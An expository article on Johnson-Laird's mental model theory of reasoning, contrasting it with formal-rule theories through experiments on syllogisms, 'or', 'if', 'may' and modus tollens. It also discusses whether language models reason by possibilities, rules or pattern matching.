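# Johnson-Laird's mental model theory of reasoning, and whether language models reason by constructing possibilities or by applying formal rules

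## Mental models, formal rules and language models: the basics

The mental model theory of reasoning is a psychological account of how people draw conclusions from what they know or hear. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird has developed it since the 1970s, for much of that time with Ruth Byrne. It holds that people build small mental models of the possibilities that a description allows and read a conclusion off them. Its oldest rival holds that people apply something like a logician's rules to the form of sentences. Psychologists have debated the two accounts for about half a century, and the debate now includes language models because they answer the same problems that psychologists set people.

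A woman who has lost her keys knows that they are in the kitchen or in the car. She searches the kitchen and they aren't there, so she concludes that they are in the car. This is an inference, a step from some statements (the premises) to another (the conclusion).

On the model account, she has two possibilities in mind, one with the keys in the kitchen and one with the keys in the car. Her search rules out the kitchen, which leaves the car. A possibility is a way things could be given the premises, and each has its own mental model, whose structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. A single model covers many detailed situations, so the model of the keys in the car applies whether they are on the seat or under it.

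On the rule account, she reduces the sentences to their form, "A or B; not A", and finds that it matches a rule that lets her conclude B. A formal rule like this depends only on the form of the sentences, so it would work equally well if nonsense words replaced "kitchen" and "car".

Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, works through a similar inference using both models and formal rules. An investor learns that either the market will pick up or she can't retire, but not both. She then learns that she can retire, so the market will pick up. A reasoner using models considers two possibilities and eliminates one. A reasoner using rules must first recast the premise as "A or not-B, and not both", because the psychological rule theories have no rule for an exclusive "or".

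### Validity, counterexamples and syllogisms

Both accounts need a standard for a good inference, and the usual one is logical validity. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. The inference about the keys is valid, and it would still be valid if the keys had been at the office all along, because validity does not depend on whether the premises are true.

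A counterexample is a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one is enough to show that an inference is invalid. *Toward a Unified Theory of Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird and Khemlani, 2014) gives an example with two premises: if the ink cartridge is empty, the printer won't work, and the printer won't work. It is reasonable to guess that the cartridge is empty, but the inference is invalid because both premises would also be true if the cartridge were full and a cable were loose.

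Validity alone is a poor guide to what people will conclude, because infinitely many conclusions follow validly from any premises. In *Models and Rational Deductions*, Johnson-Laird gives the example that "I'm in Britain" implies that it is raining or it isn't, a conclusion nobody draws. He proposes that sensible deductions keep the information in the premises, put it more simply, and reach a conclusion that the premises did not state outright. When no conclusion does all this, people tend to answer that nothing follows, even though in logic something always does.

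Much of the evidence on human deduction comes from syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises that share one term. Each premise takes one of four forms: *all A are B*, *some A are B*, *no A are B*, or *some A are not B*. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) gives a textbook example: some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists; therefore some artists are chemists. The shared term, bakers, links the premises and does not appear in the conclusion. It can come first or second in each premise, which gives four arrangements. With four possible forms for each premise, there are 64 possible pairs of premises.

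Of these 64, 27 imply a definite conclusion about how A and C are related, and 37 do not. These counts hold only if there are some As, Bs and Cs. For example, "all bakers are artists" and "all bakers are chemists" together imply that some artists are chemists only if at least one baker exists. In modern logic, "all bakers are artists" can be true even if there are no bakers, so experimenters often tell participants that people of every relevant kind exist.

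The premises "no beekeepers are artists" and "no beekeepers are chemists" are one of the 37 pairs. In a village with one beekeeper and one other resident, who is both an artist and a chemist, the premises are true, but "no artists are chemists" and "some artists are not chemists" are false. In a village where the beekeeper, the artist and the chemist are three different people, the premises are also true, but "all artists are chemists" and "some artists are chemists" are false. The same two villages rule out the four conclusions that run from chemists to artists, so no definite conclusion about artists and chemists follows.

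Syllogisms appealed to psychologists because they form a closed set of only 64 problems, so an experimenter can give every one of them to the same people. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird compared twelve theories of syllogistic reasoning with the results of six experiments and judged all of them inadequate, including those based on mental models. Researchers now use the same problems to study artificial neural networks. *AI Mental Models* (2026) treats them as a compact test of whether a network can do more than associate questions with answers.

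### From Craik to *Deduction*

The idea that people think with models predates Johnson-Laird's theory. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can anticipate events and act accordingly. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts that his favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts and a crank that predicted the tides correctly but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Craik did not extend the idea to reasoning, which he attributed to verbal rules.

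For decades most psychologists agreed with him on that point. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, wrote in 1958 that reasoning is "nothing more than the propositional calculus itself". The propositional calculus is the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "if" and "not". Johnson-Laird started close to this view. He and Khemlani cite his 1975 paper both as one of the early accounts based on formal logic and as the first proposal that people reason from models of possibilities.

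The theory then grew out of work on how people understand what they read and hear. On this view, readers build a model of the situation a text describes, and they can draw conclusions from the model that no sentence stated. Someone who learns that the triangle is to the right of the circle and the square is to the right of the triangle need only inspect their model of the layout to find that the square is to the right of the circle. Johnson-Laird and Mark Steedman applied models to syllogisms in 1978. Johnson-Laird set out the full theory in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, which Miller, in *A Model Science*, traced to seven talks at Stanford University early in 1980. In the book, Johnson-Laird demanded that psychologists state their theories precisely enough to run as computer programs, and he and his colleagues have since written such programs for many parts of the mental model theory.

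In *Deduction* (1991), Johnson-Laird and Byrne drew on experiments to argue that people reason by envisaging models of the premises and accepting what holds in all of them, not by using formal rules. At that time, the theory still agreed with standard logic about which inferences are valid. The current version does not, mainly because it interprets "or" and "if" differently.

Tests of the theory rely mainly on three predictions. First, people start from one model of the premises and often draw their conclusion directly from it. Second, they may then look for a counterexample, another model in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, and drop the conclusion if they find one. Third, problems get harder the more models they require, because people have to keep the models in working memory, the small store they use to hold and change information while thinking.

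### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It is unrelated to mental models despite the shared word. The network is a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, it predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the connections to make that token slightly more probable. Further training teaches the network to answer questions and follow instructions.

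To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each step computes P(next token | text so far). For this reason, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, a fixed mapping from the current state (here, the text so far) to a probability for each possible next state.

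Given the sentences about the keys, ending in "so they are in the", a good language model makes "car" very probable. The description above leaves open how it does this. Training rewards good predictions, and a network might learn to predict well by representing where the keys could be, by applying something equivalent to a rule, or by exploiting a pattern in such passages, where the place that nobody has ruled out tends to come last. Experiments are needed to find out what a network has learned.

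A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer. It can help because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can use earlier results. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers they can check, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first to be widely used. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so this training doesn't directly require the chain of thought to describe accurately how the model reached that answer.

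### Why the answer does not show the method

The difficulty is as clear in people as in machines. In an experiment that Johnson-Laird describes, participants thought aloud and used pencil and paper to solve problems such as this one. A box contains a blue marble or a brown one, but not both. It contains a brown marble or a white one, but not both. It contains a white marble if and only if it contains a red one. Does it follow that if there is a blue marble, there is a red one?

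It does follow that if there is a blue marble, there is a red one. The most common strategy was to draw the two possibilities in separate rows, one with blue, white and red marbles and the other with only a brown marble. Other participants turned the premises into a chain of conditionals (if blue then not brown, if not brown then white, if white then red), which looks much more like applying formal rules. Some supposed that there was a red marble and worked back to a blue one. This establishes only the converse, that if there is a red marble there is a blue one, so they got the right answer for the wrong reason. An experimenter who recorded only the "yes" answers could not have distinguished these strategies.

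A language model's chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report the process that produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by deleting written steps. General-purpose language models usually gave the same answer after a deletion, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini usually changed its answer. On its own, a chain of thought that lists possibilities one by one is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answer by considering them.

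Correct answers to easy problems do little to show whether a reasoner uses mental models or formal rules, since both produce them. The two theories make different predictions about which problems are hard and which wrong answers are common, so difficulty and errors are better evidence.

### Possibilities, rules or neither

Some argue that language models reason by constructing possibilities, others that they apply formal rules, and others that they reason in some other way. The evidence they cite is often about a related question rather than this one.

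Some evidence suggests that language models represent the situations they write about, which offers some support for the view that they reason by constructing possibilities. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested them on mechanical reasoning, where psychologists have long studied people's mental models, and found that they use internal models of the world, but in a brittle way. However, Johnson-Laird's theory requires separate models of what might be the case, and a representation of how a mechanism works falls short of that. The theory's proponents doubt that networks could build such models, and in the Mental Models Global Laboratory's *What are mental models?* they deny that networks of any depth can represent negation or disjunction. That claim needs testing on language models, and it seems hard to reconcile with how well they handle "not" and "or" in text.

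The case for formal rules draws on *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). In four experiments, language models learned logically structured rules from examples and matched the course of human learning better than symbolic programs with built-in logical concepts did. This is good evidence that a network can acquire logical concepts without having them built in. But inferring a rule from examples is a different task from deducing a conclusion by a rule of inference, and a system could be good at the first without doing the second.

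The remaining answer is that a language model does neither, but matches a problem to patterns in the text it learned from. The evidence offered for this view is that changing a problem's content can lead the model to a wrong answer, even when the correct answer depends only on the problem's form. Critics usually present this as a contrast with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested that contrast in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by giving common-sense reasoning problems to both people and language models, and they argue that the two share mechanisms. If they are right, people and language models that make the same mistakes might both be matching patterns.

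## Possibilities as the meaning of "or", "if" and "may"

In standard logic, "A or B" is true if at least one of A and B is true, and false otherwise. The early model theory kept that meaning. From about 2015, Johnson-Laird and his colleagues gave "or" and "if" new meanings based on possibilities, a change that Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018) call a radical departure from theories based on logic or probability. The model theory and standard logic now differ on some very simple inferences, so experimenters can test which one people's judgments match.

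### Building and combining models of "or"

The standard example, in Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024), in *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, is the sentence "There is a triangle or a star, or both". It refers to three possibilities, each with its own mental model: a triangle without a star, a star without a triangle, and the two together. (Intuitive models leave the absent shape out, while deliberative models mark its absence.)

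In the older theory these three models were alternatives, and the sentence was true if one of them matched the facts. In the revised theory they form a conjunction: possibly there is a triangle, possibly there is a star, and possibly there are both. Each possibility holds by default until the reasoner learns something that rules it out, but at least one must hold if the sentence is to be true. Denying the sentence leaves only the case it excluded, in which there is neither shape.

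Suppose the reasoner learns that there is no triangle. This eliminates the model with only a triangle and the model with both shapes. The remaining model has a star, so the reasoner concludes that there is a star. The eliminated models become counterfactual possibilities, things that could have been the case but weren't.

The same result comes from a general procedure for combining premises. A model of a circle and a triangle and a model of a triangle and a square are consistent, so they merge into one model with a circle, a triangle and a square. If one model contains a circle and the other contains the absence of a circle, they combine into the null model, which stands for no possibility at all. When premises have several models each, the reasoner has to try every pairing. For example, "There is a star or a square, but not both" has two models, and combining them with the three models of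 "a triangle or a star, or both" gives six pairings:

| | Star, no square | Square, no star |
|---|---|---|
| **Triangle, no star** | null | triangle and square, no star |
| **Star, no triangle** | star only | null |
| **Triangle and star** | triangle and star, no square | null |

Three possibilities remain. The only one with a square also has a triangle, so if there is a square, there is a triangle. This conclusion is in neither premise.

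If every pairing gives the null model, the premises contradict each other. Combining the null model with anything else gives the null model again, so the only conclusion is that something is wrong with the premises. In standard logic, by contrast, a contradiction validly implies every conclusion. Johnson-Laird and Ragni give an example. From "the market may fall tomorrow", one can infer "the market may fall tomorrow or there may be a rhinoceros in your bath, or both", since adding an alternative cannot make a true sentence false. The contradictory premise that the market cannot fall tomorrow then rules out the first alternative, so it follows that there may be a rhinoceros in your bath.

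People don't reason this way. In one experiment, participants read that a pilot who falls from a plane dies, and that a particular pilot fell from a plane but did not die. They tried to explain the conflict by suggesting that the plane was on the ground, that he landed in deep snow, or that he was already dead.

### What "may" and "if" refer to

In the model theory, saying that something may happen presupposes that it may not. A presupposition is something that a sentence and its negation both take for granted. Someone who says "It may rain" takes for granted that it may stay dry, and vice versa. Aristotle noticed that each of these claims seems to follow from the other.

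This inference is invalid in modal logics, the logics of "possibly" and "necessarily". In all but the simplest of them, "it is raining" implies "possibly it is raining", because whatever is the case is possible. If "possibly it is raining" also implied "possibly it is not raining", a fact would imply that its opposite is possible.

The same presupposition gives a conditional its meaning. In "If there's a circle then there's a triangle", the *if*-clause introduces the possibility of a circle, in which there is also a triangle. This possibility presupposes that there may be no circle, in which case there may or may not be a triangle. The conditional therefore refers to three possibilities: a circle with a triangle, a triangle without a circle, and neither. It rules out a circle without a triangle.

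Pierre Barrouillet and his colleagues asked children to list the possibilities for rules such as "if you wear a white shirt then you wear green trousers". Eight- and nine-year-olds tended to list only the white shirt with the green trousers. Children of 11 and 12 added the case with neither, and 14- and 15-year-olds tended to list all three, as adults do. Working memory capacity predicted the number of possibilities a child listed better than age did. The older children needed no extra facts to list more possibilities, so the increase looks like a growing ability to hold several in mind.

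The presupposed possibilities hold whether the conditional is true or false, so observing them does not help to decide whether it is true. A circle with a triangle supports the conditional, and a circle without one refutes it. The model theory thereby avoids a well-known oddity of standard logic. In standard logic, "if something is a black hole then it has massive gravity" is equivalent to "if something doesn't have massive gravity then it isn't a black hole", so a teddy bear, which fits the second sentence, ought to support the first. In the model theory the two sentences are not equivalent, and only black holes are evidence for a claim about black holes.

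The revised theory also no longer follows standard logic in counting "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. As Oaksford, Over and Cruz (2018) point out in *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, the older model theory did, and so it endorsed inferring "if you become a chain smoker, your health will improve" from "you will not become a chain smoker".

### Necessary and valid

The revised theory needs its own standard of correctness, which is necessity. An inference is necessary if its conclusion refers only to possibilities or facts that the premises refer to, and denies none of them. Necessary inferences therefore preserve possibilities, rather than truth as valid inferences do. Many inferences are both valid and necessary, including the one from the missing triangle to the star.

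"Possibly it is cloudy" is a necessary conclusion from the premise "It is cold or cloudy, but not both", because the premise refers to that possibility and to the possibility that it isn't cloudy. "It is cold or cloudy, or both" is not necessary, because it adds a third possibility, that it is both. "Possibly it is cloudy, and it can't be cold" is not necessary either, because it denies the possibility that it is cold, to which the premise refers.

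The two standards come apart in both directions. Consider first:

*It is cold or cloudy. So, possibly it is cold.*

In the model theory, this inference is necessary because its conclusion is one of the premise's possibilities. But it is invalid in every standard modal logic. If it is cloudy and cannot be cold, the premise is true because one of its parts is true, and the conclusion is false. Such inferences seem so natural that a reviewer of one of Johnson-Laird's papers called them obviously valid.

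In the other direction:

*It may rain. So, it may rain or freeze, or both.*

The inference from "it may rain" to "it may rain or freeze, or both" is valid in modal logic. Modal logicians treat "it may rain" as true if it rains in at least one possible world, a complete way things might be. "It rains or freezes, or both" is also true in that world, so the conclusion must be true if the premise is. In the model theory, the conclusion doesn't follow necessarily, because the premise doesn't refer to freezing.

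A third divergence is that the model theory predicts people will merge possibilities that are consistent with one another, to save working memory. Given that Ann may be in Bath and that Ben may be in Ayr, they would conclude that Ann may be in Bath while Ben is in Ayr. This inference is invalid, because Ann might go to Bath only on days when Ben is elsewhere. They would not merge the possibilities that Ann is in Bath and that Ann is in Ayr, since she cannot be in both.

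### The experiments

In *Modality, probability, and mental models*, Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2016) ran three experiments with sentences about the future, such as a prediction that space tourism would become popular or that new materials would make antigravity possible, or both. Khemlani, Hinterecker and Johnson-Laird (2017) report the acceptance rates for the first of these experiments in *The provenance of modal inference*. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2018) ran two experiments on sentences about people in cities. In one, 53 adults judged 27 inferences, and in the other, 51 adults judged 16. The table shows five of the inferences, with A and B standing for everyday sentences.

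| Inference | Valid in standard modal logic? | Necessary in the model theory? | Accepted | Rates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B or both; so possibly A and B | No | Yes | 82% | Khemlani and colleagues |
| Possibly A and possibly B; so possibly (A and B) | No | Yes | 92% | Johnson-Laird and Ragni |
| A or B but not both; so possibly A and B | No | No | 10% | Khemlani and colleagues |
| A or B but not both; so A or B or both | Yes | No | 3% | Khemlani and colleagues |
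| Possibly (A or B but not both); so possibly (A or B or both) | Yes | No | 21% | Johnson-Laird and Ragni |

In the second of the 2018 experiments, participants accepted 89% of the inferences that were necessary but invalid and 24% of those that were valid but not necessary. Overall, their answers agreed with the model theory 83% of the time and with modal logic 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. In experiments published in 2020, people also tended to accept the inference from "possibly it's raining" to "possibly it's not raining", and the reverse inference.

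The model theory fits some results less well. One inference in the 2018 study is correct in both logic and the model theory: if it isn't possible that A or B or both, then it isn't possible that A or B but not both. Only 31% accepted it, probably because most readers find "not possible" combined with "but not both" too hard to follow.

A second awkward case is the inference from "A or B or both" to "A or B but not both". It is neither valid nor necessary, because the conclusion denies that both can occur, yet about a third of participants accepted a version with "possibly" in front. To simulate the first 2016 experiment, Khemlani and colleagues gave their program a looser standard, which accepts a conclusion if the premises support each of its possibilities, even if it leaves others out. The program fit the data best when it applied this standard three-quarters of the time. The match was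 then almost perfect, but the setting was chosen to fit the same data, which covered only four inferences.

An experiment on Spanish readers provides stronger evidence, because it changed the content of an inference but kept its form. Isabel Orenes and Johnson-Laird gave participants the premise that Ana read *Don Quixote*. Participants tended to reject the conclusion that she read *Don Quixote* or a newspaper, or both, but to accept the conclusion that she read *Don Quixote* or a novel, or both. Both inferences are valid and have the form "A; so A or B, or both", so a rule that applied to the form alone would treat them alike. But the participants knew that *Don Quixote* is a novel, so for them the premise already referred to her reading a novel. Johnson-Laird calls this effect of knowledge on the interpretation of a sentence "modulation".

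There is also evidence that people keep track of possibilities that did not occur. Participants saw a picture of a journey that ended in Bath, where the only other possible destination was Slough, and judged the sentence "You arrived at Bath or at Slough". They tended to say that it was true and couldn't have been false. When the road to Slough was blocked, they tended to say that it was true but could have been false. In standard logic the sentence is simply true in both cases.

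### Permission to have the sole

A waiter says that you can have sole or lobster, and you infer that you can have sole. Logicians call this the paradox of free choice permission, because the inference is invalid in standard logics of permission. If only lobster were allowed, "you can have sole or you can have lobster" would still be true. In the model theory, the waiter's sentence refers to a conjunction of permissions, one for sole and one for lobster, so each follows.

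Johnson-Laird, Quelhas and Rasga (2021), in *The mental model theory of free choice permissions and paradoxical disjunctive inferences*, tested the idea in four experiments with Portuguese-speaking volunteers, mostly young women and mostly students. The first experiment had 173 participants. From "You are permitted to do A or B", 98% inferred that they could do A (or B, in half the cases), and 96% refused to infer that they must do it. From "You are obligated to do A or B", 78% inferred that they could do one of the named actions, and 69% refused to infer that they must do it.

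The second experiment, with 139 participants, tested inferences about what may be true rather than what is permitted. Some inferences dropped an alternative ("It is possible that A or B, so it may be that A"), and others added one ("It is possible that A, so it may be that A or B"). Participants accepted 91% of the first kind and 29% of the second. In standard modal logic, the first kind is invalid, and the second is valid if "or" allows both alternatives to be true.

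The 29% average combines results that varied with the order of the clauses. Only 56% rejected the added "or B, or both" when the premise was the first clause of the conclusion, compared with 77% when it was the second. The model theory does not explain this difference, and a rejection rate of 56% is weak support for the claim that the inference strikes people as wrong.

The fourth experiment, with 105 participants, tested quantities rather than permissions and possibilities. From "Few of the students chose acting or else dancing", 64% inferred that few chose acting. When "all" replaced "few", 84% refused to infer that all chose acting. The authors compare this to musical chairs. If girls or else boys occupy all the chairs, there is room for only one group, but if they occupy only some, both groups fit. A single model of "few" has room for a few actors and a few dancers, so people draw both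 conclusions. The inference from "few" is wrong, because if three of four students chose acting and one chose dancing, the sentence would still be true of the dancers.

### Conversation, probability and other logics

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, held that "or" means in English what it means in logic, and that conventions of cooperative conversation, such as not saying less than one knows, supply the rest of what it conveys. If a man says that his wife is in Oxford or Cambridge, his hearers can therefore infer that he doesn't know which. Grice called such extra conclusions implicatures. On this view, people accept "cold or cloudy, so possibly cold" because a speaker who knew it couldn't be cold would have said it was cloudy. In the same way, the waiter conveys that sole is available if and only if lobster is, and "you can have sole" follows validly once that premise is added.

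Johnson-Laird and colleagues reply that implicatures come from whole utterances, whereas these inferences also arise from clauses within them. "Everybody knows that you can have sole or lobster" implies that everybody knows you can have sole. The linguist Danny Fox and others have repaired the Gricean account by adding a silent "only" to the grammar, which can apply to part of a sentence. But their version does not predict the inference when each clause has its own modal verb, as in "You're permitted to speak or you're permitted to sing". In the first experiment, 94% of participants drew this inference.

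Their other reply is that an implicature adds a premise, and adding a premise can never make a valid inference invalid, so implicatures alone can't explain why people reject "it may rain, so it may rain or freeze, or both". A Gricean can answer that people dislike conclusions that are less informative than the premise. This seems a fair answer, though it needs two principles where the model theory needs one. People also withdraw these conclusions when they learn more, but that doesn't count against the Gricean account. Johnson-Laird and colleagues concede that it is compatible with both implicatures and default possibilities.

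Psychologists who take probability as the standard for reasoning raise a different challenge. For them, a one-premise inference is good if its conclusion cannot coherently be less probable than its premise. Oaksford and colleagues object that this standard was never meant to describe every judgment people make, and that nobody had worked out how to assign probabilities to sentences like "possibly A and B". They add that the experiments used peculiar English. Of 355,615 uses of "or" in the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English, only 819 came with "both". Spelling out "or both" also puts the conclusion into the premise, so participants may have been matching words.

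That criticism applies to the 2016 experiments. It is weaker against the first experiment on permissions, which used a plain "or" and found the same pattern. A clash of wording also doesn't fully explain why people reject the step from "but not both" to "or both", since they are more willing to make the reverse step, where the wording clashes just as much.

The critics' more serious charge is that the revised theory leads to absurdities. Suppose we are told that Mary is in the library or working on her computer, or both, and then the library's website shows that the library is closed. Anyone would conclude that she is working on her computer. But if the first sentence implies that she is possibly in the library, the website contradicts it, and we should conclude that the first sentence was false. *How to infer possibilities* (Hinterecker, Knauff and Johnson-Laird, 2019) replies that standard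 modal logics do not set the right norms for such inferences, and that each possibility holds only unless there is information to the contrary. The news about the library removes two of the three possibilities and leaves the one in which Mary is only working on her computer.

That deals with the objection about the library, but another is harder to answer. If "it's raining" does not imply "it's raining or freezing", it seems one could assert the first and deny the second without contradiction. But denying the second means that it is neither raining nor freezing, which contradicts the first. The procedure for combining models correctly gives the null model here, so the theory must give up the principle of standard logic that a conclusion follows exactly when denying it contradicts the premises. Its supporters can say that everyday reasoning doesn't obey that principle, but they then need some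 other account of what makes an inference correct.

Oaksford and colleagues press this point by asking for a proof that the revised system is consistent. The 2019 reply calls it unrealistic to demand a sound, complete and decidable system for everyday reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of a psychological theory, but it is less satisfying when the theory also classifies some common inferences as errors, because that requires a standard to judge them by.

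The critics propose that people call something possible if nothing they know rules it out. This explains why people accept "possibly A and B" after "A or B or both" and reject it after "A or B but not both", and it could be added to the older model theory without changing what "or" means. The proposal has more trouble with other inferences that people reject, such as the one from "it may rain" to "it may rain or freeze, or both". Nothing in "it may rain" rules out freezing, so on this proposal alone people should accept the inference.

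Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who work on logic and artificial intelligence, defend logic more directly. They hold that human reasoning is logical, and Bringsjord identifies the model theory itself with a non-standard logic. Johnson-Laird and colleagues reply that the theory can be called a logic if the term covers a system with no formal rules of inference, no fixed meanings for "or" and "if", and intuitive models that produce errors by design. This reply narrows their claim. The experiments are evidence against logics that contain the standard treatment of "not", "and", "or" and "if", but they leave open whether some other logic could describe the same judgments.

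### The same inferences in language models

These inferences are a useful test of whether a language model follows textbook logic or ordinary usage. A model that followed textbook logic would reject "cold or cloudy, so possibly cold" and accept "it may rain, so it may rain or freeze, or both", while one that followed ordinary usage would do the reverse.

Two studies from 2024 tested language models on inferences of this kind. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang gave 29 models, including GPT-4, inferences with "if", "might" and "must". All the models made some basic mistakes, though fewer when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Even the best gave inconsistent answers across related inferences, and their answers about complex conditionals did not match the judgments reported for people. In *Experimental Pragmatics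 with Machines*, Polina Tsvilodub and her colleagues used language models to repeat some experiments on what people infer from sentences with "or". The best models mostly agreed with people, even on fairly fine distinctions between kinds of inference.

On this evidence, language models interpreted "or" as people do, but when "if" was combined with "might" or "must", their answers did not reliably match either people's judgments or logic. Those models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models get far more training on mathematics, where "or" has its logical meaning, so they may have moved closer to logic.

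Even if a language model's verdicts agreed with people's, that would not show that it represents possibilities, since it could have learned those verdicts from its training text. The contrast between the novel and the newspaper suggests a better test. An experimenter could invent a book title, state in one prompt that the book is a novel and in another that it is a cookbook, and ask each time whether "Ana read it" implies "Ana read it or a novel, or both". The inference has the same form in both prompts and the title appears nowhere in the training text, so if the verdict changed, the change would have to come from what the prompt says about the book.

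## Reasoning by formal rules, and how to tell it from reasoning by models

The test with the invented book title would work because a formal rule depends only on a sentence's form, not its subject. To look for rules more generally, in people or in machines, researchers need to know which rules to expect. The psychologist Lance Rips gave the most detailed answer in his 1994 book *The Psychology of Proof* and implemented his theory as a computer program called PSYCOP. Martin Braine and David O'Brien proposed a similar set of rules. Psychologists call the position these three share mental logic.

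### The rules and how they build a proof

In both theories, a reasoner extracts the logical form of the premises, finds a rule that matches it, and derives whatever the rule allows. The result may match another rule, and the chain continues until it reaches a conclusion. The rules come from natural deduction, a type of logic with rules for introducing words such as "and", "or" and "if" into a proof and rules for eliminating them. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Deductive reasoning*, gives examples of the kind that these theories use:

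| Rule | From | Derive |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce "and" | A; B | A and B |
| Eliminate "and" | A and B | A |
| Introduce "or" | A | A or B |
| Eliminate "or" | A or B; not A | B |
| Eliminate "if" (modus ponens) | If A then B; A | B |
| Introduce "if" | Supposing A leads to B | If A then B |
| Reductio ad absurdum | Supposing A leads to a contradiction | Not A |

The last two rules depend on suppositions, which are assumptions that a reasoner makes for the sake of argument.

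Some of these rules can be applied endlessly. From A and B one can derive "A and B", then "A and (A and B)", and so on. Braine dealt with this by building the effect of such a rule into safer ones. Rips let PSYCOP use such rules only backwards, starting from a conclusion to be proved. To prove "A and B", for example, the program looks for a proof of A and a proof of B and then stops. This works well when an experimenter supplies the conclusion. Johnson-Laird points out in *Deductive Reasoning* (1999) that when participants draw their own conclusions, the theory has to assume that they guess a conclusion and then try to prove it.

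The best argument for mental logic is that simple inferences work on any subject. Someone who knows nothing about atonality can still conclude, from "if it's atonal then it's nondeterministic" and "it's atonal", that it's nondeterministic. In *A Logical Design for the Mind?*, a review of Rips's book, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996) argue that people must therefore be able to represent sentences at a very abstract level. They add that people everywhere reason from suppositions, as in natural deduction. Rips's experiments also gave mental logic some support. The theory fit people's judgments of whether conclusions followed, the time they took to understand proofs, and their memory for proofs, which was worse for lines that depended on a supposition.

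Mistakes are harder for the theory to explain, since all of its rules are sound. Rips assumed that rules are sometimes unavailable, at random, and estimated from his data how often this happens. He estimated that the rule for introducing "and" was always available, while the rule for introducing "or" was unavailable more than 80% of the time. Cosmides and Tooby think this is a strange way to design a mind. If a proof needed three rules, each available 80% of the time, a reasoner could complete it only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Understanding the grammar of a sentence seems to take at least as many steps, and people almost never fail at it.

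The figure for "or" makes some sense, because people do tend to reject the step from A to "A or B, or both". But PSYCOP gets this result from a number that Rips fitted to the data, whereas the revised model theory predicts it from the meaning of "or".

### Modus ponens and modus tollens

Modus ponens is the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Johnson-Laird gives an example of modus tollens from a power station. If a test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough. It isn't rotating fast enough, so the test is not to continue. He suggests that a failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster.

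By rules, modus ponens takes a single step. Modus tollens has no rule of its own in these theories, so it takes a short proof:

1. If the test is to continue, the turbine is rotating fast enough. (Premise)
2. The turbine is not rotating fast enough. (Premise)
3. The test is to continue. (Supposition)
4. The turbine is rotating fast enough. (Modus ponens, from 1 and 3)
5. The turbine is rotating fast enough and it is not. (Introducing "and", from 2 and 4)
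6. The test is not to continue. (Reductio ad absurdum, from 3 and 5)

Logic allows modus tollens as a rule, but Rips and Braine left it out because people find it harder than modus ponens.

By models, a person who hears the conditional builds one intuitive model, in which the test continues and the turbine is rotating fast enough. They also make a mental note that there are other possibilities, in which the test doesn't continue, but they leave these blank. If they then learn that the test is to continue, the blank possibilities drop out and the one model gives the answer. If they learn instead that the turbine is too slow, the one model drops out and only the blank remains, so it seems that nothing follows. To get the right answer, they have to fill in the blank with deliberative models:

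| Test | Turbine | After learning that the turbine is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| continues | fast enough | eliminated |
| does not continue | fast enough | eliminated |
| does not continue | too slow | remains |

Both theories predict that modus tollens is harder than modus ponens, and it is. The rule theory attributes the difficulty to extra steps and the model theory attributes it to extra models, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

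Changes to the task are more informative. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues used the model theory to predict that modus tollens would be easier when "not B" came before the conditional, and their experiment confirmed it. Someone who starts with a model of the slow turbine is more likely to think of the cases in which the test stops. Byrne and Alessandra Tasso found that people also make the inference more often from "if A had happened, B would have happened", which brings to mind what actually happened. The proof has the same steps in every version, so the rule theories predicted neither effect. A rule theorist could add an assumption about which premises prompt a search for a contradiction, but only after seeing the results.

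Even modus ponens inferences depend on more than the form of the premises. From "if he went fishing then he had fish for supper" and "he went fishing", people infer that he had fish for supper. Byrne (1989) found that they are less likely to do so after also reading "if he caught some fish then he had fish for supper", which suggests that he may have caught nothing. Guy Politzer and Braine replied that the extra sentence makes people disbelieve the original conditional, so they reject a premise rather than the rule. Byrne answered with a version in which people drew fewer inferences even though they found the conditional as believable as before.

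### How each theory can imitate the other

Modus tollens is one case of a general problem, which is that a perfect reasoner with rules and a perfect reasoner with models would accept exactly the same inferences. Logicians have proved that, in the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", formal rules can derive every valid inference and no invalid one, and someone who goes through all the possibilities is checking validity directly. Perfect reasoners of both kinds would also agree in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", although no procedure is guaranteed to detect every invalid inference there.

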